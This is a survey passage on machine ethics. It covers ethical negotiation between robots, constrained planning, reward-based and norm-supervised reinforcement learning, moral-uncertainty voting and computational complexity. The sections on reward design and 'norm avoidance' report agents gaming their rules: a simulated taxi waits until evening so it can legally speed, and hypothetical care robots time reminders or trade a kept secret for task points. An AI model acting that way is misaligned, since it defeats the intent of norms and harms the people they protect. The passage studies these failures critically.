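Jiminy settles a conflict by applying one set of priorities to every stakeholder, while another group of designs keeps each person's priorities separate. In these designs, machines acting for different people exchange offers, and each evaluates the offers it receives by its own user's ethics.

Most research on automated negotiation concerns prices, with each side trying to get as much as it can. *Don't You Agree with My Ethics?* (Memon, Scoccia and colleagues, 2023) proposes using negotiation to settle ethical conflicts instead. A machine might then give up something its user wants because the user's ethics favour the other person.

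An earlier, similar proposal is the "empathic agent" in *Empathic Autonomous Agents* (Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren, 2019). In the paper's example, two vehicles reach a bottleneck that only one can enter at a time. Vehicle A takes twice as long to get through as vehicle B. If A goes first, A scores 1 and B scores 0.8. If B goes first, A scores 0.9 and B scores 1. If each vehicle pursued only its own best score, both would drive and crash. Empathic agents instead choose the order with the higher product of the two scores. The product is 0.8 if A goes first and 0.9 if B does, so A waits.

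This requires the agents to know each other's scores and to share a system of values that makes the scores comparable. Kampik and colleagues acknowledge that full knowledge is unrealistic. The later designs avoid both requirements.

### Hard and soft ethics

The machines negotiate only about choices that the law leaves open. Two robots may negotiate over which takes the lift first, but not over whether to overload it. Floridi (2018) calls the ethics of such open choices *soft ethics*, or "post-compliance ethics", which concerns what people ought to do beyond what existing norms require, without breaking them. Floridi's *hard ethics* includes the moral arguments that shape or challenge the law, but robot designers use the term more narrowly, for the laws and official rules that a robot must always follow.

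The boundary between hard and soft ethics is less clear in care. Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026), in *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*, expect a care robot to guarantee its patients' safety as a matter of hard ethics. They also expect it to adapt to each patient's soft ethics, for example by not forcing a patient to take a pill if that would injure her dignity. When a patient refuses a medicine she needs, someone still has to decide whether hard or soft ethics applies.

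Donati and colleagues also accept that such systems will serve people with opposite values, much as a free press does. A user could tell a robot to give disabled people the lowest priority, unless the law forbids it.

### Profiles, status and impact

A *disposition* is a tendency to behave in a certain way in given circumstances. A glass is disposed to break when dropped, and a brave person is disposed to face danger. Dispositions come in degrees, and they may show in one context but not another.

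Memon, Filippone and colleagues (2025), in *RobEthiChor*, use this idea in a design for robots that compete for something only one can use at a time, such as a lift with room for one wheelchair. Each robot stores two kinds of information about its user:

- The *ethical profile* is a list of dispositions, such as "give precedence to elderly people", each with a grade for how much it matters to the user. The grades can differ between contexts such as an airport and a hospital.
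- The *user status* is a list of true-or-false facts about the user, such as being elderly, injured or late for a flight. The user enters them in an app, and the robot can add others, for instance from a boarding pass.

Each fact activates a disposition. The *ethical impact* of letting someone go first is the sum of the grades for the dispositions that their status activates. The grades come from an individual's profile, so two people can give the same claim different totals.

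The robots then follow an *alternating-offer protocol*:

1. The sender makes a request and discloses one fact about its user.
2. The receiver uses its own user's profile to add up the grades for the facts disclosed so far. It compares this total with the one for all of its own user's facts.
3. If the sender's total is higher, the receiver accepts and gives way. Otherwise the two switch roles, and each new offer adds one fact to those already disclosed.

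The robots never exchange profiles. Each comparison uses a single profile, so the method never compares one person's scores with another's. If one user doubled all her grades, the result would stay the same.

RobEthiChor takes the profiles as given. Donati and colleagues describe how a questionnaire might supply them. In one scenario, the ticket machine at a post office breaks down, and a clerk starts writing queue numbers by hand. Respondents say whether they would stop to help, then rate four possible reasons from 1 to 5: the effects on others, the effects on themselves, social norms and personal experience. The model uses the answers to infer what the person would do in similar situations, which may differ from what the person thinks is right. This inference depends on people behaving fairly consistently.

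### Alice, Bob and one robot

Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, apply the protocol inside a single robot, which takes each user's side in turn. In their example, a robot in a shopping mall is guiding Alice to a bathroom. She has a small child with her, and her need is urgent. Bob, who is elderly, interrupts and asks the robot to take him to the pharmacy. These are the relevant grades:

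| | Alice's profile | Bob's profile |
|---|---|---|
| Small child | 4 | 5 |
| Urgency | 3 | 3 |
| Elderly | 2 | 4 |
| **Alice's full claim** | 7 | 8 |
| **Bob's full claim** | 2 | 4 |

The interrupting user makes the first offer. If Alice discloses the child before the urgency, the negotiation takes two offers:

| Offer | Facts disclosed | Receiver's comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bob | Elderly | 2 for Bob, 7 for Alice | Alice's side rejects |
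| 2. Alice | Small child | 5 for Alice, 4 for Bob | Bob's side accepts |

The robot carries on to the bathroom. If Alice discloses the urgency first, RobEthiChor's rules need four offers:

| Offer | Facts disclosed | Receiver's comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bob | Elderly | 2 for Bob, 7 for Alice | Alice's side rejects |
| 2. Alice | Urgency | 3 for Alice, 4 for Bob | Bob's side rejects |
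| 3. Bob | None left | None | Bob's side keeps listening |
| 4. Alice | Urgency, small child | 8 for Alice, 4 for Bob | Bob's side accepts |

The third offer is empty, which lets Bob's side stay in the negotiation after disclosing everything it has. Reichert and colleagues describe a simpler rule, under which a user with nothing left to disclose quits. The second negotiation would then end without agreement after Alice's first offer, although both profiles favour her.

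Each of RobEthiChor's robots starts with the fact its own user grades highest, which for Alice is the child. Whether an offer succeeds depends on the receiver's grades, which the sender can't see, so this choice is only a guess, though a sensible one.

### What the bargaining adds

Gradual disclosure protects privacy when two robots negotiate. In the shorter negotiation, a robot acting for Bob would never learn that Alice's need was urgent. Reichert and colleagues acknowledge that a single robot has to hold both users' data from the start, though it doesn't share either user's data with the other and deletes the data when it is no longer needed.

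A robot with all the data could also skip the offers and compare the full claims under each profile. This usually gives the same answer, as long as every fact counts in a person's favour and both sides can finish disclosing. Bob's side eventually gives way if both profiles favour Alice, but neither side does if each profile favours its own user. The protocol therefore mostly tests whether two people already agree about who should go first. This is useful because people who want the same lift may well agree about who needs it more, but it involves no compromise between conflicting ethical views.

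The order of offers can decide the outcome when each user's profile favours the other person. Suppose one user is elderly and the other disabled, and each grades the other's condition higher. The receiver accepts the first offer, so whoever makes it goes first. In the single-robot design, the interrupting user would win because the current user grades that user's condition higher. With longer lists of facts, the user who needs fewer disclosures to persuade the other side wins, even if the other user has the stronger claim.

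Reichert and colleagues argue that working step by step makes the decision easier to explain. The robot could tell Bob's side which fact changed the result. But a comparison of two totals is also easy to explain, so the advantage seems modest.

### The tests

Memon and colleagues ran RobEthiChor on two real wheeled robots. They invented ten personas, with 17 dispositions and 27 possible status conditions between them, and had every pair negotiate in an airport scenario and a hospital scenario. Each scenario had 45 pairs, with four runs per pair.

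| | Airport | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 180 | 180 |
| Agreement | 140 (77.8%) | 132 (73.3%) |
| No agreement | 40 (22.2%) | 48 (26.7%) |

The negotiations took 0.67 seconds on average and at most 1.07 seconds. Repeated runs always gave the same outcome, whichever side started. For 16 pairs the outcome differed between the airport and the hospital, so the context-dependent grades affected decisions.

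Reichert and colleagues tested self-negotiation with a simulated robot and ten fictional users. Each of the 45 pairs negotiated twice, swapping the roles of current and interrupting user. All 90 outcomes were as expected. In separate timing tests, decisions took about 1.0 to 1.6 seconds, including about one second of start-up time.

In both studies, the researchers worked out the expected outcomes by hand from the same profiles and statuses they gave the robots. For RobEthiChor, a second researcher repeated this work independently. A perfect match is good evidence that the programs follow their rules, but not that the rules are fair or that a real Bob would accept waiting. An agreement rate above 73% does not measure how good the protocol is, because the rate depends on how generous the researchers made the personas. Memon and colleagues acknowledge that they had no real users' profiles,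 and they plan to study whether people accept the results.

RobEthiChor's negotiations took longer when more conditions applied to each user, because the robots then had more offers to exchange. The length of the profile alone seemed to make no difference. When the software ran on the robots, a negotiation took 11.5 seconds on average with 100 conditions per user, a number Memon and colleagues reasonably consider unrealistic. Time grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, but these results provide little evidence of how long decisions with more parties or more possible actions would take.

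### Adding up conditions

Both designs add up the grades for a person's conditions, so several minor conditions can outweigh a serious one. For example, three conditions graded 2 outweigh an emergency graded 5. Overlapping conditions can also count twice, as when someone is elderly and has age-related health problems.

Two of RobEthiChor's personas show how much this can matter. One is a pregnant athlete with an injured leg, and the other is a retired teacher who is elderly and not a native speaker. The following totals assume that each of their conditions activates the closest disposition on the list, with the athlete's prenatal care counting as a medical need:

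| Context | Profile | Athlete's claim | Teacher's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Athlete's | 13 | 10 |
| Airport | Teacher's | 9 | 14 |
| Hospital | Athlete's | 17 | 16 |
| Hospital | Teacher's | 14 | 13 |

These totals fit the reported outcomes, which were no agreement at the airport and a win for the athlete at the hospital. Memon and colleagues attribute her win to the teacher's willingness to put injured people and medical needs first. But at the hospital he is also injured and has medical needs, so those grades cancel out, as do the grades for emotional distress, which they both have. That leaves her pregnancy and crowd stress (3 + 1) against his age and language (1 + 2). Without the crowd stress, which he graded lowest of her conditions, the two claims would tie and he would not give way.

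Adding the grades also treats them as amounts. Both papers formally define a profile as an ordering of dispositions, and an ordering doesn't show that a grade of 4 is worth two grades of 2. A designer could instead compare only each person's highest-graded condition. That would stop minor claims from accumulating, but it would ignore the difference between someone with one serious problem and someone with three.

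The totals also leave out much of the situation, such as whether Alice is ten metres from the bathroom or Bob needs only a minute of help. Reichert and colleagues suggest adding a small adjustment for how willing the current user is to be interrupted, based on factors like how far the task has progressed.

### False claims and self-serving profiles

An extra condition strengthens a user's own offers and makes the other side's less persuasive. Suppose Bob falsely claims a health condition and anxiety in crowds. These score 5 and 3 in Alice's profile, so his full claim there rises from 2 to 10, above her 7. They score 3 and 1 in his own profile, so his claim there rises from 4 to 8, equal to Alice's. Under RobEthiChor's rules, his side now holds out until Alice's concedes, and the robot leaves her and her child to take him to the pharmacy.

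Reichert and colleagues assume a cooperative setting in which users trust the robot. The robot verifies some emergencies, for example by scanning a boarding pass, and detects others with its sensors, but it would struggle to do either for anxiety. The researchers leave deliberate deception to future work, which might weigh each claim by how likely it is to be true. Users may withhold a fact, but they can lose their turn by doing so, which puts people with conditions they would rather keep private at a disadvantage.

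Someone can gain an advantage without lying by choosing grades that suit their own circumstances. Reichert and colleagues argue that the system isn't egoistic because a profile applies the same grades to everyone. This rules out a disposition such as "give precedence to Bob", but an elderly Bob could still give old age a 5 and everything else a 1. Even the invented teacher believes that elderly people, people with health problems and non-native speakers should have priority, and he belongs to all three groups.

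### When neither side gives way

If the negotiation fails, the robots fall back on a built-in rule such as first come, first served. The other person then waits, or their robot looks for another lift. Emergencies covered by hard ethics can override the negotiation at any point.

This fallback in effect decided more than a fifth of the airport runs and more than a quarter of the hospital runs. In these runs, each user's profile favoured that user, so the ethical profiles had no influence on the result when people's views conflicted. Giving priority to whoever arrived first is easy to check and treats everyone alike, but it ignores need.

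The fallback also rewards stubbornness in the current user. In the single-robot design, the current user, who arrived first, keeps the robot if there is no agreement. A current user whose profile always puts their own claim first can therefore never lose a negotiation. An interrupting user gains nothing by doing the same, because they keep waiting if there is no agreement.

### Three or more people

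Both systems negotiate between two parties at a time. Reichert and colleagues suggest handling larger groups by running several two-party negotiations and combining the results, but they don't settle how to combine them. For example, they ask what the robot should do if several interrupting users agree that one of them should go first but the current user disagrees.

Separate negotiations can also contradict each other. Suppose three people want the robot, each with a single condition, and their profiles contain these invented grades:

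| | Small child | Elderly | Disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's profile | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Elderly person's profile | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Disabled person's profile | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The elderly person gives way to the parent, the parent gives way to the disabled person, and the disabled person gives way to the elderly person. Every negotiation ends in agreement, but the agreements form a cycle, so they don't determine whom the robot should serve. Condorcet found the same kind of cycle in majority voting.

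Negotiation research has protocols for larger groups. According to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025), the most widely adopted is the stacked alternating-offers protocol, in which any agent may accept the most recent offer or make a new one. This orders the discussion, but a designer would still need a rule for cases where only some of the parties agree.

Autili and colleagues add that deciding who takes part, who represents them and what information they disclose is itself an ethical matter. They leave open how a negotiation should account for affected people who can't or don't take part. In the mall, the robot negotiates only for registered customers who have supplied a profile, so no one makes an offer for a stranger who urgently needs help but has never installed the app.

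## Connecting ethical judgement to action

A vote, an argument or a negotiation gives the care robot a verdict such as "remind him again", but acting on that verdict affects the robot's later choices. A reminder during the patient's favourite programme may annoy him so much that he refuses every later one. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (2023) uses the term *myopic* for systems that consider each decision on its own. To avoid this, designers have to connect the ethical component to the part of the machine that plans ahead or learns from experience.

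### Markov decision processes

The usual model for choices that unfold over time is the *Markov decision process*. It has four parts:

- the *states* the world can be in, such as "dose due, television on"
- the *actions* available in each state
- the *probability* that an action in one state leads to each other state
- the *reward*, a number for each step that measures how well it serves the task

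A *policy* specifies an action for every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so any earlier event that matters, such as a promise or a failed reminder, must be included in the state.

Suppose an outcome is worth 10 points if the patient takes his pill and 2 if the robot has to call the nurse. A reminder during his programme has a 50% chance of working, and if it fails, the robot calls the nurse. Waiting until the programme ends subtracts 1 point but raises the chance to 80%.

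- Remind now: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6
- Wait, then remind: −1 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.4

A robot that compared only immediate rewards would remind him now, because waiting starts with a loss. A robot that looks ahead waits.

Researchers call these totals *Q-values*. A planner calculates them from known probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the robot doesn't know the probabilities, so it estimates the Q-values by trial and error. After each step, it moves its estimate part of the way towards the sum of the reward it received and the highest Q-value in the new state. For example, if its estimate for reminding now is 6, the reminder works and that sum is 10, a robot that moves a tenth of the way raises its estimate to 6.4.

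Nothing in this calculation is ethical unless the designer puts it there. There are four main places to do so:

| Placement | Input | Output | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A checker after the planner | Candidate plans and ethical principles | The least objectionable plan | All the candidates may be bad |
| A constraint on the planner | A model of the task and a moral rule | The best policy that satisfies the rule | No policy may satisfy it |
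| Judges that set the reward | The state after each action | A score that the agent learns to increase | A large task reward can outweigh the score |
| A supervisor over a learning agent | The state after each action and the stakeholders' norms | A count of violations, separate from the reward | The agent may exploit exceptions |

### Checking plans

In 2016 Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues added an ethical check to the planning of an autonomous aircraft. Nallur explains that they used *model checking*, which builds a mathematical model of a system and its surroundings and tests whether the effects of every action meet given criteria. This let them verify that the aircraft would choose a plan that raised no ethical concerns or, if every plan raised some, the one that raised the least. This requires the designer to rank the ethical principles, since breaking two minor rules may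 be better than endangering people on the ground.

This kind of checker examines whole plans, so it can reject one that starts harmlessly and ends badly. But the proof holds only for the model, and Nallur objects that the method assumes a context the designers foresaw. A checker also can't improve on the plans it receives. If the care robot's planner proposes only waiting or calling the nurse, the checker can't suggest texting the daughter. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) describes a design by Bremner and colleagues that partly solves this problem, because its ethical component can ask the planner for new plans.

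Vanderelst and Winfield built a checker that runs while a robot is moving. Every few seconds, it simulates the results of the robot's next action, and if it predicts harm, it interrupts the robot and gives it a new goal. It scores harms according to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, with injury to a human counting most. Nallur considers this fragile because one typing error in the scores could reverse the robot's priorities.

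### Constraining the planner

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, build the ethical requirement into the planning problem itself:

*maximise V(π) over all policies π, subject to ρ(π)*

Here *V(π)* is the expected total reward of policy *π*, and *ρ(π)* is true if the policy satisfies a moral principle. The planner considers only policies that satisfy the principle, however large the reward from violating it.

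They tested three kinds of principle on a simulated car that had to cross a city:

- **Forbidden states.** No action may have any chance of leading to a forbidden state.
- **Duties.** Each neglected duty carries a penalty, and the expected total must stay within a tolerance.
- **Examples.** In each state, the car may do only what a moral exemplar did there.

Svegliato and colleagues associate these with divine command theory, W. D. Ross's theory of duties and virtue ethics, though they acknowledge that their versions are simplified. They define the *price of morality* as the largest difference, across all states, between the value of the best policy the principle permits and that of the best policy without the principle. The reward in this test reflected travel time, so the price of morality represents added travel time.

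| Principle | Setting | Price on three journeys |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | No speeding | 15%, 15%, 20% |
| Forbidden states | No speeding, and below the limit among many pedestrians | 21%, 22%, 28% |
| Duties | Low tolerance | 16%, 17%, 24% |
| Duties | High tolerance | 8%, 7%, 19% |
| Examples | Cautious driving | 21%, 22%, 28% |
| Examples | Cautious driving that also avoids highways and crowded places | 41%, 94%, 30% |

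The second and fifth rows are identical because the two principles allow the same driving at the same speeds. The results here therefore depended heavily on the details the designers filled in, not on the choice of moral theory. With high tolerance, the car sometimes sped on the first road of one journey and then drove carefully, so it used the tolerance as an allowance to use up.

A designer could instead subtract points from the reward for bad driving. To compare the two methods, Svegliato and colleagues asked seven experts in planning and robotics to program the same moral requirements both ways. With the constraint, every policy met the requirements and was as fast as the requirements allowed. With the altered reward, most policies were either too aggressive or needlessly slow. The constraint took an average of 24 minutes to program, and the altered reward took 45. The sample was small,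 but the result fits the general worry that small changes to a reward can change behaviour unpredictably.

Sometimes no policy satisfies the principle. Outside a simulation, this is likely if the principle strictly bans forbidden states, because almost any action has a tiny chance of leading to one. Svegliato and colleagues suggest handling conflicts between stakeholders by requiring the policy to satisfy several principles at once, which makes it even more likely that no policy will qualify. If the patient forbids all calls to his family and his daughter insists on hearing about every missed dose, the robot can satisfy both only by making sure that he never misses a dose.

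The model of the city also represents pedestrians only as light or heavy traffic, with no preferences of their own. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein) extends the method to problems where the planner needs a moral community, a set of parties whose interests count.

### Letting judges set the reward

AJAR, a framework that Benoît Alcaraz and colleagues developed, trains a learning agent with a panel of software judges. Alcaraz describes it in the thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. Each judge is responsible for one moral value and holds a graph of arguments for and against the agent's conduct. For example, "high gas emissions" counts against environmental sustainability, but "not often activated" can defeat that argument. After each action, the judge works out which arguments apply and survive the others'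 attacks. One suggested formula for its score is

*score = arguments for / (arguments for + arguments against)*

with ½ if no argument on either side survives. The program then combines all the judges' scores with the reward for the task, and the agent learns to increase the result.

This formula ignores how strong the arguments are. A single trivial argument in favour scores 1, while nine weighty ones and one minor objection score only 0.9. If the program then simply adds the scores together, points for the task can outweigh points for moral behaviour. For example, if the privacy judge gives the care robot 1 point for keeping a secret, the robot will still reveal it to earn 2 extra points on its task. Alcaraz accepts such trade-offs between moral values but not when they involve norms, which are obligations. He also describes AJAR's way of combining scores as largely arbitrary.

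This placement lets the agent keep learning when people's ethical views change. Chaput and colleagues developed two algorithms for this, QSOM and QDSOM, and tested them on simulated households that share energy. Each household must decide how much energy to consume and how much to buy. If each amount can be any whole number of watt-hours from 0 to 1,000, these two choices alone give about a million possible actions. The algorithms use *self-organising maps*, which group similar situations and similar actions, so the agent can learn about a limited number of typical ones. QSOM and QDSOM adapted to changes in the reward and performed better than standard learning algorithms.

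An abstract from AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, similarly reports that energy-sharing agents with software judges learned to comply even when the judges' rules changed. But an agent that learns from rewards has to try different actions, so it will probably break the new rules for a while before it follows them.

### Norms that outrank reward

Alcaraz's newer design, π-NoCCHIO, puts a supervisor over a learning agent and keeps ethics out of the reward. The supervisor contains stand-ins for the stakeholders, as in Jiminy, but they debate only whether a norm applies in the state the agent has reached. Suppose a norm forbids stopping on the road, and a self-driving taxi has stopped there. The taxi company's stand-in argues that taxis may stop for passengers. The law's stand-in answers that a parking spot is nearby, which defeats the exception. The norm therefore applies, and the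 supervisor sends the agent a −1 for the violation.

The agent learns two Q-values for every action, one for reward and one for violations. When it chooses, it first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward. Alcaraz gives this example of a taxi in a city with a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour and a customer waiting nearby:

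| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives on to the parking spot at 50. If the designer had instead subtracted a penalty for each violation, stopping on the road would still have been the best choice with any penalty below 40. A larger penalty would work here but could fail on a day when the reward was higher.

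A strict order also has a drawback, since the slightest risk of a violation outweighs any benefit. Alcaraz therefore offers a version with a tolerance. Suppose one action has no expected violations and a reward of 10, and another has 0.2 expected violations and a reward of 15. With a tolerance of 0.3, the agent takes the second. The tolerance also keeps small estimation errors from determining the choice.

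Alcaraz tested both versions on a simulated taxi in a grid of 100 squares, with three norms (no speeding, no driving on the pavement, no stopping on the road) and two stakeholders, the taxi company and the law. After two million training steps, the taxi had learned to avoid violations and scored 77 points out of a possible 79. It lost the other two points because it couldn't tell when morning was about to end, which affected where it could pick up its passenger. In a second environment, it scored the maximum of 140.5 without any violations. In a third, it learned to obey a simulated human who sometimes cancelled the exceptions to the speed limit. In the fourth, a shortcut crossed the pavement, and only the version with a tolerance took it.

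These tests show that the mechanism works in a small world with a few clear norms. Alcaraz compared the two versions only with each other, and no real taxi company or passenger supplied any arguments.

The agent has learned the norms by the end of training, so the designer can remove the stand-ins before releasing the product. Removing them protects the manufacturer's secrets, and investigators can reconnect them after an accident. But without more training, the agent can't follow a new norm. It also learns by breaking norms, so training has to take place where violations do no harm.

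### Extracting arguments from decisions

Somebody has to write the stakeholders' arguments, and few patients or passengers have the time or expertise to do it. Alcaraz's program ARIA extracts the arguments from records of past decisions. Each record lists the facts of a situation and whether the person took a particular action. ARIA treats every possible fact as an argument. It starts with a graph that contains only the decision, then searches through graphs that differ by one attack to find the one with the fewest wrong predictions. If two graphs have the same number of errors, it chooses the one with fewer attacks.

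On six standard datasets, ARIA's predictions were right 91.5% of the time on average, compared with about 89.5% for a common type of classifier. The advantage came entirely from one dataset, on heart disease. On the other five, ARIA's average was slightly lower than the classifier's. The six datasets cover votes in the US Congress, medical diagnoses, flowers and wine, and none is about social norms.

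In a more relevant test, which used 200 records based on the Moral Machine's car dilemmas, ARIA's graph predicted 98.4% of the choices it was tested on. In one case, the graph favoured saving two people who had crossed the road legally over five who had crossed illegally, and ARIA could identify legality as the main reason. Showing that reasoning is useful because many people would reject it.

ARIA finds only the exceptions to a norm, so the designer needs another method to identify the norm itself. Alcaraz also tested ARIA separately from π-NoCCHIO. The taxi's arguments were written by hand, so there is no evidence yet of how an agent would behave with extracted arguments.

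### Norm avoidance

The taxi with the perfect score exploited an exception to the norm against speeding. The exception applied to a taxi running late with a passenger, and the rules counted any evening trip with a passenger as late. Waiting without a passenger carried no penalty, so the taxi waited until evening and then drove fast.

Alcaraz calls it *norm avoidance* when an agent arranges circumstances so that a norm no longer applies, then does what the norm was meant to prevent. Some people did this during Covid-19 lockdowns by adopting dogs so that they could go outside. A care robot that is allowed to call the nurse only after two unanswered reminders might give both while the patient is in the shower, so that it can finish its task sooner.

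On Alcaraz's definition, an agent avoids a norm if it does something the norm would forbid, an exception has suspended the norm, and neither of these excuses holds:

1. Something other than the agent caused the exception, and the agent had no way to reach its goal while complying with the norm.
2. The exception arose while the agent was complying with the norms in pursuit of a goal, and it could not have reached that goal without causing the exception.

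(The formal wording requires only one of the excuses to fail. But it would then condemn a car that drives on the pavement because an obstacle blocks the only road, which Alcaraz considers correct.)

To apply the definition, the agent has to estimate whether it caused the exception. Alcaraz holds the agent responsible if it took an action that made the exception more likely than another available action would have. The agent then ranks its options by a longer list of priorities. It first minimises violations, then breaches of norms that it suspended itself. After that it considers its goals, then its compliance with norms that others suspended, and finally its reward.

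Alcaraz tried three versions of this idea on six small cases. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one case, while the three versions behaved correctly in four, five and six. Since Alcaraz designed the cases and decided which behaviour was correct, the results mainly show that the programs implement the definition.

One of those decisions is debatable. An agent uses less energy than it needs because it is sharing with its neighbours, which happens to trigger an exception that lets it buy cheap energy and store it. Alcaraz considers this correct because sharing is a goal in its own right. But an agent with enough goals could find an innocent reason for triggering almost any exception.

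### Learning from corrections

People could also correct an agent when they notice that its behaviour is wrong. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Lisa Dargasz develops an agent that learns moral reasons from such corrections. Her example is a delivery robot that has to cross a narrow bridge. It may meet people on the bridge, whom it could push into the river, and people who have fallen in and will drown unless it rescues them.

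The robot's reasons take the form of *default rules*, which apply unless something more important overrides them. One rule is that if a person is in the water, the robot should rescue them. Another is that if a person is on the bridge, the robot shouldn't push them off. If the robot can't follow both rules, it follows the one with higher priority.

At first, the robot may have no rule about people in the water, so it ignores a drowning person and delivers its package. A *moral judge*, who could be a group of stakeholders, then tells the robot that it had a reason to rescue the person. The robot adds this reason as a rule and applies it wherever the same fact appears. It can learn priorities from similar corrections.

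Separate components turn the obligations into action. For a prohibition, a *shield* can block any action that might push someone off the bridge. A rescue takes many steps, so the robot trains a neural network to carry it out. During a rescue, the robot sets its delivery aside to pursue a moral goal, which goes further than penalising violations.

Unlike a score, a correction gives the robot a reason that people can inspect and dispute. But the robot may misapply a rule that leaves out relevant facts. If it had learned to rescue anyone in the water, it might drag out a swimmer and need another correction. The first correction also comes after someone has drowned, so the robot should learn in simulation. Dargasz's first experiments used a simulated world, with a rule-based program as the judge. They showed that the agent could learn reasons and act on them, but not how it would cope with human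 judges who disagree.

### Votes for moral theories

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, address disagreement directly by letting an agent act while it is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory has a *credence*, which is the probability that the theory is correct, and influences the agent's choices in proportion to it. The agent learns how good each action is according to each theory, including the later consequences. Ecoffet and Lehman tried two ways of combining the theories:

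- In *Nash voting*, each theory has a limited budget of votes and learns how best to spend it. The program weights the votes by credence.
- In *variance voting*, the program rescales each theory's Q-values by how much they typically vary, multiplies them by the credence and adds them up.

Uber researchers compared the methods on versions of the trolley problem. In one, a runaway trolley is about to hit a crowd. The agent can do nothing, switch the trolley to a track with two people on it, or push a large man into its path. Utilitarianism favours pushing the man, since only he dies. A theory that forbids using a person as a means favours doing nothing. Switching is a natural compromise, but according to VentureBeat's *Uber researchers investigate whether AI can behave ethically*, Nash voting never chooses it. Nash voting also doesn't give utilitarianism more influence when the crowd is larger.

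In their slides, Lehman and Ecoffet report that variance voting does both, but that its choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available. Elessar, the location-sharing agent, has the same weakness. Lehman and Ecoffet consider such trade-offs inevitable and cite Arrow's theorem.

Learning adds a difficulty that an ordinary vote doesn't have. Standard Q-learning assumes the agent will always take the best action later. Q-values learned this way for each theory are too optimistic, because the other theories also influence later choices. Ecoffet and Lehman call this the *illusion of control*. Their variance method avoids it by learning from the actions the agent actually takes.

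*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* explains that a designer can train an agent in simulation under many different credences in ethical theories and then set the current ones, so the agent doesn't need retraining if the designer's credences change. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, propose a similar idea that doesn't involve learning. They imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

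Much of this could work for people as well as theories. The care robot could learn separate Q-values for the patient, his daughter and the care provider. The daughter might accept waiting tonight if the robot would call her tomorrow, but not if her father would get his way again, and the illusion of control would hide that difference. If the patient seldom minds what the robot does but minds very much tonight, rescaling over many evenings would give his objection more weight than usual, but it wouldn't show whether he felt more strongly than his daughter.

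Credences can't be used to weight people. A theory with a credence of 5% has little influence because it is probably wrong, but there is no such doubt about whether a neighbour matters. The designer would have to weight people by some other standard, such as how much the decision affects them. Credences also add up to 100%, so adding a theory reduces the influence of the others. If the robot weighted people in the same way, each new visitor would reduce the patient's say over his own medicine.

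## Why the computation grows out of reach

A care robot that learned separate Q-values for the patient, his daughter and the care provider would need a number for every combination of person, action and state. With three people, four actions and states described by 20 yes-or-no facts, that makes 12,582,912 numbers. A fourth person would increase the total by a third, but one more fact would double it. *Computational complexity theory* studies this kind of growth, and many of its results apply to the methods machine ethics uses to represent and combine preferences.

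### Easy and hard problems

Complexity theory counts steps instead of seconds because computers differ in speed. A problem of size *n* is *tractable* if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The class *P* contains the tractable yes-or-no problems. When *n* is 60, *n*² is 3,600, but 2ⁿ is more than 10¹⁸, and a computer performing a billion steps a second would need over 36 years to complete 2ⁿ steps.

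*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can easily check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 friendships, but nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying every possible group.

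A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is *NP-complete*. *PSPACE* contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Even a little memory allows a very long computation, since a 60-bit counter takes up only a few bytes but can count past 10¹⁸. PSPACE includes all of NP, and the hardest problems in PSPACE are *PSPACE-complete*.

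Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that no NP-hard problem is tractable. On 3 December 2026, Fortnow wrote that the question was still open. AI has recently proved a related result, that two algebraic classes called VP and VNP are different. But Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this doesn't settle the original question, because the algebraic circuits in the proof could be much weaker than ordinary ones. Fortnow doesn't expect to see a proof that P ≠ NP in his lifetime, but Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, feels that one "is not far" (quoted in Basu and Sabin, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, 2026).

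In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the *exponential-time hypothesis* is false, which changes what "NP-hard" implies about running time. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any setting of some yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of simple logical conditions. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than that, though still faster than any fixed power of the number of variables. It provides nothing new for some other problems in NP, such as the travelling salesman problem, whose best algorithms still take roughly 2ⁿ steps. A proof that an ethical decision is NP-hard therefore shows that no method can always solve it in tractable time unless P = NP, but not that solving it takes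 2ⁿ steps.

### From one action to a plan

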